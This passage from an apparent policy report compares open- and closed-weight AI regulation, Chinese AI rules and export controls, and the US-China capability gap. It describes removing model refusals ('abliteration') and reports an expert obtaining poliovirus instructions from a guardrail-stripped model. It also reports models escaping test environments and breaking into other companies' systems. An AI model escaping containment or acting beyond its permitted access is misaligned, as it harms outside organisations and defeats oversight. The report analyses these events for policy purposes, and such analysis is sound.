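|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Developer or licensed host can keep them | Host can keep them; the developer has none | Only the user has any |
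| Cutting off a user | Possible | Possible, but the user can go elsewhere | Impossible |
| Correcting a fault | One update reaches everyone | Each host decides whether to install it | The user decides |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Each host can drop it | Nobody can withdraw every copy |

The Blaze's opinion column *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) applies this difference to exports. It argues that the case for licensing is stronger when a deal hands over more lasting capability, and that allies should normally get access to a monitored service. American export law has worked in almost the opposite way. In 2024 the Commerce Department found it much harder to control models that anyone could download than closed ones, according to Al Arabiya's *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024). If that is still true,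 the tool that took Fable 5 off the market would work badly against an American open-weight model even before anyone had copied it.

### How much is a better test worth?

An example with invented numbers shows why testing before release matters more for open weights. Suppose Heron can do something dangerous, testers have a 10% chance of missing it, and criminals will cause $10 million of damage a month if they do. If Heron is closed, its developer notices and fixes the problem after one month. If Heron is open, the damage lasts two years, until the potential victims have improved their defences.

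Closed: 0.1 × 1 × $10 million = $1 million expected loss

Open: 0.1 × 24 × $10 million = $24 million expected loss

A second round of tests that halved the chance of a miss would save $500,000 for the closed model and $12 million for the open one. If the second round cost $2 million, it would be worth doing only for the open model.

The result depends on the closed model's developer noticing the misuse, which may not happen, and on criminals being unable to get the same ability elsewhere. If another open-weight model already offers it, holding Heron back prevents much less harm.

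Open-weight models also need a different test. Safeguards can make a closed model acceptable, because customers can't easily remove them. But outsiders can turn an open-weight model into what hobbyists call an "abliterated" version, which no longer refuses requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that this removes refusals without making the model more capable. A tester should therefore remove the refusals first, train the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker would, and then judge the modified model.

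Two models with the same abilities might then get different results. A closed Heron with a good filter could pass, while an open Heron would fail unless the developer weakened the ability itself. A spy who copied the closed Heron's weights would in practice have an open model, so good security at the developer is one condition for giving a closed model the easier test.

### The 2024 advice to wait and watch

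In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to act, but not restrict them yet. One chapter, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, weighs three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks, or promoting openness.

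Restricting the publication of weights might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone who wanted to build a weapon, but it would also stop outside researchers from examining the model and might push talent and investment abroad. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. Monitoring would preserve the benefits of openness and give officials time to hire experts, but it would cost money and might achieve little if done badly.

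The chapter also warned that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers didn't restrict weights. This point has become more important. Al Arabiya reported that in 2024 a Beijing research laboratory said most Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama, so American restrictions might have slowed China down then, but by 2026 American companies were building on Chinese models.

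NTIA thought monitoring required information about both open and closed models, but the Trump administration's testing framework of August 2026 covers only closed ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that month that open models have a "tremendous role", according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing*. The government can still test an open-weight model without anyone's permission once it is released, but it loses the chance to find a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights.

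### For and against a common review

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University objects to this exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He argues that a developer should have to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights. He opposes a general ban on open models, but wants the government to be able to ban particular models that fail.

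One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured something. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after releasing the model to the public. Meta was also planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt that version from the tests its predecessor needed. The timing supports his view, because a developer could no longer withdraw an open model if a similar problem were disclosed four weeks after release.

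Critics reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can remove them in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer, though that doesn't prove the instructions would work. MacCarthy says that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by distillation or further training. This understates the difference, because customers normally train a closed model through its developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training examples and close the account. A better reply to the critics is that a review can test the model without its safeguards, so the ease of removing them is a reason for stricter testing.

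Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies take the opposite position. In an open letter of July 24, 2026, they said that open-weight models strengthen competition, spread the gains from AI and may be an important path to safety. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes that letter and one sent two days earlier by Y Combinator, a firm that backs start-ups, with 178 other founders and companies. The Y Combinator letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Its signatories said that cutting off models from abroad would be a "tax on intelligence" for American start-ups, while foreign competitors could keep using them.

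These are good arguments against a ban, but they are weaker against a test. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on an open model would hardly be affected if the model came out a month later. The model's developer might be affected much more, especially if a review found a danger that the developer could remove only by making the model worse. The July 24 letter asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions", and whether a compulsory test counts as one depends on what happens if a model fails it.

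### Staged release and an antitrust trade

A developer could also widen access in stages. Under one proposal in the NTIA chapter, the developer would first offer the model through a controlled service and publish the weights only if no serious harm appeared over a sufficient period. Heron's developer, for example, might launch a hosted version on March 1 and plan to publish the weights on September 1. By then it would have six months of logs, and it could still cancel the release of the weights.

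The weakness is that ordinary customers of a hosted service can't alter the model as attackers will once they have the weights. Six months without incident would show that Heron's filters held, which matters little once anyone can run the model without them. Officials would learn more from the hosted stage if selected outside testers could remove the safeguards and retrain the model during it. The delay would also hurt developers, since a rival could publish a similar model in the meantime.

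Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, focuses instead on how to get more American open-weight models. Developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The paper proposes granting them this "safe harbor" on the condition that they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have passed each one.

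Some companies now build on Chinese models because they can't tell when the next American one will appear, and the schedule would help them. But the trade works only if the developers need what the government offers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation by April.

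A company that would rather sell access to its model than give it away has little reason to dispute the result when an evaluator fails the open version. The safe harbour would need a rule for that case, such as a deadline for publishing a weaker version that passes.

### Chinese models on American machines

Rules that bind only American closed developers do not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download. A House committee report of November 2026 called such models "widely used" in the American economy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) says the report examined three companies, including Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it less flexibility.

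On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American tokens went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. The report says this figure may drastically understate their use because it excludes private copies. It could also overstate their share of the whole market, because it leaves out usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody seems to know the true share, which is a gap in monitoring.

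Members of Congress have proposed several responses, and they differ greatly in reach:

- The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would keep a public list of models from foreign adversaries and bar federal agencies from using them, with some exemptions. A sponsor called it a "clear firewall", according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).
- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in September 2026, would promote American open models and require regular announcements about the risks of foreign ones, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial from Chinese state media.
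- The US Senate's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would go furthest, by banning imports of Chinese AI technology.

A firewall around government computers is the easiest option to justify, because agencies hold secrets and can choose their own suppliers. But it would not change Airbnb's software, stop a criminal from using Kimi K3 against a hospital, or give officials any information about a Chinese model before its release.

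An import ban would reach private companies, but lawmakers would have to define which models count as Chinese. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The question already arises with Anysphere's coding model. A ban could also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate July's attack after American models refused to help.

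Whether anyone could enforce a ban depends partly on the model's size. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that only law-abiding Americans would obey. MacCarthy answers that people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the file, or a cloud company to run it, and that both are subject to American law. He has a point about the largest models. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, so most people would have to rent the chips. A ban would make it harder to rent them from a provider in the United States, but not from one in another country, and it would do little about models small enough to run on one good computer.

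Monitoring closed American models still helps indirectly with this problem. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. If testers found in March that a closed model could break into hospital networks, hospitals might have until July to repair their systems before an open model could do the same. They would have that time only if the testers warned them promptly, which is an argument for sharing results more widely than the government does now.

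### Do the big developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Large developers of closed models began asking for tougher rules as cheaper open models were taking their customers. "It's very suspicious timing," Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware. She thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a Chinese state-media column, goes further, claiming that Anthropic's safety case is a way to protect its business. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and calls them a public good, but says that nobody can withdraw them after release.

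Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which also enforces competition law, has made the charge in Washington. After Amodei called in September for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could slow development together, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". He was giving his personal opinion and named no company. A year earlier, an FTC official had warned at a forum in Seoul that hasty AI rules could entrench Big Tech (FTC, 2025).

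Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears a "safety cartel", although he believes that many of the companies' safety views are sincere. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", or lasting advantages over competitors. Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The worry is therefore that rules might give the companies a lasting advantage that they mostly don't have yet.

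The reporting laws are poorly designed for that purpose. The heavier duties in California's law fall only on companies with large revenues, and Anthropic's draft bill has similar thresholds. A start-up with ten engineers would have few or no duties under either, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to meet all of them.

The largest companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold still have some advantage over the smaller ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The expense would be noticeable to a mid-sized challenger, though it's small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

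Revenue thresholds give less protection against duties that no open developer can perform, whatever its size. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement, which also covers slowing or suspending a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Meta could do that for a model on its own servers but not for copies on other people's. Unless the duty covered only copies under the company's control, it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model. Clauses like this favour closed developers, whoever wrote them. Both kinds of developer can meet a duty to test or to report incidents.

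Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in 2026. These incidents are evidence that the danger is real, since the companies are unlikely to have staged something so embarrassing to win a regulatory advantage. Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped from a test environment, according to researchers cited by MacCarthy, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems. The incidents therefore support regulating the companies that are asking for rules, and give those companies little basis for claiming that open models are more dangerous.

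Lobbying in 2026 hasn't clearly favoured the closed developers either. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open models partly to a campaign led by Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run both open and closed models. The closed developers now face government reviews that their Chinese competitors avoid.

Distrust of the companies also doesn't settle whether to regulate them. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act. Von Thun points to the European Union's testing and incident duties as a better model than rules the industry writes for itself.

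Ferguson's warning applies best when two measures are combined. If the leading American developers agreed to slow down while Chinese open models stayed on the market, customers could switch to those models, and the developers would lose money. If Congress also shut out the Chinese models, the agreement could let the American developers release less and charge more. Lawmakers who wanted the safety benefits of a slowdown could guard against this by keeping the market open to any model, foreign or domestic, that passed the same tests.

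## What does China require of its own developers?

In China, a new chatbot must pass a government review before the public can use it. No American law sets a general requirement like this. The argument that domestic rules would hand the lead to an unregulated competitor therefore rests on a doubtful premise if that competitor is China. But the Chinese review mostly covers political and other unlawful content. Rules on hacking, biological weapons and models that escape control are newer, and as of December 2026 most of them are still drafts, guidance or promises by companies.

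### Before a chatbot can launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces them. Suppose a Beijing company had built Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and wanted to offer it to the Chinese public. It would have to take these steps:

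1. Check the training data. Staff examine samples for unlawful material and reject any source in which it exceeds 5%.
2. Test Heron's answers and write a security assessment based on the results.
3. File with the CAC through its provincial office, handing over the assessment, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
4. Label what Heron produces. Since September 2025, AI-made content has needed a hidden label in the file's data and, in many cases, one that people can see.
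5. Display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others by asking them questions.

The filing duty covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings. A chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly count. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office.

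By October 31, 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of the lighter registrations. They completed 133 filings in September and October, about two a day. Registrations are growing much faster, from 68 apps in May and June to 224 in September and October, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The notices don't give the number of rejections or the average waiting time, so outsiders can't tell from them how hard it is to pass.

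The Chinese system has no compute threshold, so a small model that writes poems goes through the same filing as one that can hack as well as Heron. The American state laws apply to few models besides the largest.

The Interim Measures also don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Heron's developer could use the model internally for months without filing anything. If Heron broke into another company's server during a test, the Measures wouldn't require a report, although China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents might apply to the victim.

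### What the content test measures

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), which later became a national standard. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

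The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The set it should answer includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every question related to politics.

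These pass marks make some sense for content that does its damage by reaching many people. They would be far too low for weapons. If Heron had a 10% chance of giving working instructions each time someone asked, a person who asked ten times would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these behaviors.

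### Labels and artificial companions

Chinese authorities have written roughly 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to an official cited in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The article's examples concern ethical risks, the protection of minors, and the use of AI in schools, commerce and health care.

Outsiders can see enforcement most clearly in labelling. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. An official can check a label by opening a video, but checking whether a laboratory properly tested its model for hacking skill takes experts and access.

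Separate rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on July 15, 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users that they were talking to a machine, interrupt them after two hours of continuous use, and bring in a human if someone spoke of suicide. Before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents. The filings that the CAC announced for September and October included one human-like service. The rules address the same concerns as the American bills on companion chatbots.

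### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

In September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to AI agents and open-source models. Mills presents its controls as mandatory, but the 2024 and 2025 versions were guidance without penalties, so the new one may well be too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

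In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, also signed a set of safety commitments that covered testing their models for dangers. Some have recently taken precautions with particular models. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

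They had good reason to be careful. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive hacking material out of the training data is cost-effective but can't eliminate the danger. Without independent tests, it is hard to know how much hacking ability these models still have.

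The developers were also responding to government signals, so their restraint was only about as voluntary as OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6. But Z.ai's review came two months before the clearest signal, which suggests that fear of an export ban was not the only motive.

### Announcement 48

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It proposes 40 new entries for a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 bans and 17 licensing requirements among the AI entries.

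One proposed ban covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if the AI passes set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data law (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks.

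The entry that matters most for frontier models would require a licence to export their core technology, including weights, source code and architecture. It applies if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The first condition uses the same threshold as California, but reaching it would lead to a decision about who abroad may have the technology, rather than to public documents about the model's dangers. No released Chinese model had reached the threshold by October 20, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

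Four Chinese models exceeded the second limit: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of that size with only 750 billion. If that is right, developers could stay below the limit by building smaller models and lose little performance.

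The top-ten condition could cover such a model, but it is vague. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that the measures include training efficiency and how often people use the model. An efficiently trained, popular model could therefore need a licence even if its abilities were ordinary.

Heron, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would meet the first condition. The table shows how the proposal would treat different ways of offering Heron abroad, based on MOFCOM's answers to the press, which ITHome reprinted.

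| How the Beijing developer offers Heron abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website or an app | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| By publishing the weights | Automatic licence |

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and it doesn't when a foreign customer uses Heron through an API.

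Companies don't need these licences yet, but since October 16 they have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or letting it pass into foreign control. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases, and exports already under way must be registered too. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

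The duty to register is a form of monitoring. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The clause on foreign control also responds to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, and the new catalogue would let them treat a similar sale as an export.

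### When does publishing weights count as an export?

MOFCOM has promised that technology already in the public domain is outside the controls, and that a company that open-sources its technology will get an automatic licence almost as soon as it reports the export. The first promise covers Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July. It doesn't help with a new model, because the weights are still secret when the developer decides to publish them.

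New releases therefore depend on the automatic licence, and MOFCOM has not explained when officials could delay or refuse one. If they never can, the licence is only a notice requirement, though it would still give the government advance notice of a major open release. Otherwise, it is an ordinary licence that officials have promised to grant quickly. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the easier procedures as exemptions until the final rules appear.

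It is also unclear whether publishing weights already requires registration. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. Either MOFCOM counts publication as an export, or both companies thought it safer to assume so.

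The comment period ended on November 15 without settling any of this. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a state-media commentary from November 17, repeated the promise of "immediate approval upon filing". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on December 3.

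### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". People on both sides of this question quote the speech, and some listeners concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight models.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some people read too much into Xi's line about openness. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

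Beijing gains a lot from open-weight models. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, and they undercut American companies' prices. Releasing them also suits developers that don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for Beijing to act on open models than dissidents using them against the Communist Party, which is the common prediction. He finds the dissident scenario unlikely because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. On cyberattacks, he cites a US–UK assessment that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as lagging significantly, which may explain why officials allow the weights to be released.

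That reason weakens as the models improve. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might come to share the American view that such models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October proposal as a sign that Beijing wants people to know it can stop the outflow, even though it isn't doing so now.

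Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which is weak early evidence of a tighter policy. The company also kept its flagship Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before anyone had proposed these controls, and it can charge more for a model that nobody can download. Over the next year or so, it seems most likely that Chinese companies will keep publishing weights after removing some of the hacking ability, and that officials will quietly hold back a model that worries them.

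### How unregulated is the rival?

China regulates AI, despite claims that it doesn't. Chinese developers face a review before public launch that their American competitors don't, and the review covers far more companies than any American frontier law does.

The narrower claim that China does little to stop its developers from building AI with dangerous abilities is harder to refute. The ban proposed in Announcement 48 would stop a company from exporting AI that writes malicious code, but not from building it at home or supplying it to the Chinese military. The filing rules wouldn't prevent this either, because they apply only to services for the public. The export proposal therefore offers some reassurance to Americans who worry about criminals getting hold of Chinese models, but not to those who worry about the Chinese state.

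Enforcement could also be stricter or looser than the texts suggest. Webster writes that Chinese officials can block a release "through legal or other means", and informal pressure may leave no public record. The CAC announces the services that complete a filing, and the public learned of the first export registrations from a state-affiliated account, which had an incentive to report that they went smoothly. In their new AI dialogue with Beijing, American officials could ask how many models the CAC has rejected, and whether it rejected any for their hacking ability rather than for political reasons.

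## Would domestic rules cost a country its lead?

China reviews chatbots before launch, but opponents of new American rules fear that even a regulated China will overtake American developers. The strength of their argument depends on how long the American lead is, how much a particular rule would shorten it, and what else affects it.

### The case against new rules

Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying of AI and China, "We want to make sure that we keep that lead," and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". David Sacks, whose concerns reportedly helped stop a draft executive order in May 2026, said the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American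 chips*. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Investors and industry executives use similar language. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough as AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind the US".

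Some people who want to slow AI down accept part of the argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. He thinks that if they slow down more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

The full argument is that Congress should wait for clear proof of harm before it regulates, because it can always regulate later but may not be able to win back a lost lead. One reason is that AI now helps to build AI, so a country that loses the lead may keep falling further behind, and a month lost today could do more damage than a month lost later. Another is that the leader gets the first use of each new ability. American organisations could use Mythos to repair their systems before similar models spread. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese military might have had that time to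 break into American systems. A third is that the harm from a bad rule is hard to see, because nobody can point to the model that a company never built.

Opponents think domestic rules could weaken a country's lead by delaying releases, adding costs, imposing conflicting state requirements, driving investment abroad, and turning voluntary reviews into licensing. These would affect the lead to different degrees, and some would hardly affect it.

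### How long is the lead?

Most estimates of the capability gap come from release dates. A tester takes the follower's newest model, finds the leader's earliest model that performed as well, and counts the months between the two releases.

CAISI did this with China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the scores with a method developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

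p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method on a model released in June.

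Other testers compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of the models' country of origin. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* uses a separate cyber index for a more recent comparison of hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short hacking tasks and a few simulated networks. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the newest figures, which come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He uses a single version of an Artificial Analysis index so that changes in the index can't distort comparisons over time.

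| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall; 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |
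| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models on the day the open one came out, general ability | Mostly 2–6 months; 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The gap between open and closed models differs somewhat from the gap between China and America. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but these comparisons leave out Alibaba's closed flagship, and Raschka's list includes Amazon's Ergo, which trailed by 175 days. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The article adds about two months, by its writer's own estimate, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

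The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own list of tests before seeing the results, and included some that aren't public. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, and when all the models score near 100%, the test can't show which is ahead. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if an outside host runs the open model badly.

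The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI shows a widening one.

Some headlines give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. These figures measure performance, so a 3% gap could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how fast the leader is improving on the test used.

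A gap also looks smallest on the day the follower releases a model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but the Claude model was by then 93 days old. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

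UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the Chinese model significantly behind the newest American ones at hacking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute therefore went too far when he concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up at the frontier, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

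The lead has shrunk in at least one field, hacking. UK AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. During that time, no American law made developers wait for a safety review before launching a model, so something else must have caused most of the change.

### What would a 30-day review cost?

This example assumes a four-month lead, which is near the low end of the estimates and so makes a delay look worse. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finishes it on March 1, and a Chinese rival releases an equally good model on July 1. Without a review, customers have Heron for four months before the rival's release. With a fixed 30-day review, Heron launches on March 31 and the public lead falls to three months.

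Reviewing the next model doesn't shorten the lead by another month. If the developer finishes that model on September 1, it launches on October 1, and the rival matches it on January 1, three months later. Ten models in a row would each launch a month late, but the lead would still be three months, because the developer's engineers could train each new model while officials tested the last one. The government could also use Heron during the review, so the military's head start wouldn't have to shrink.

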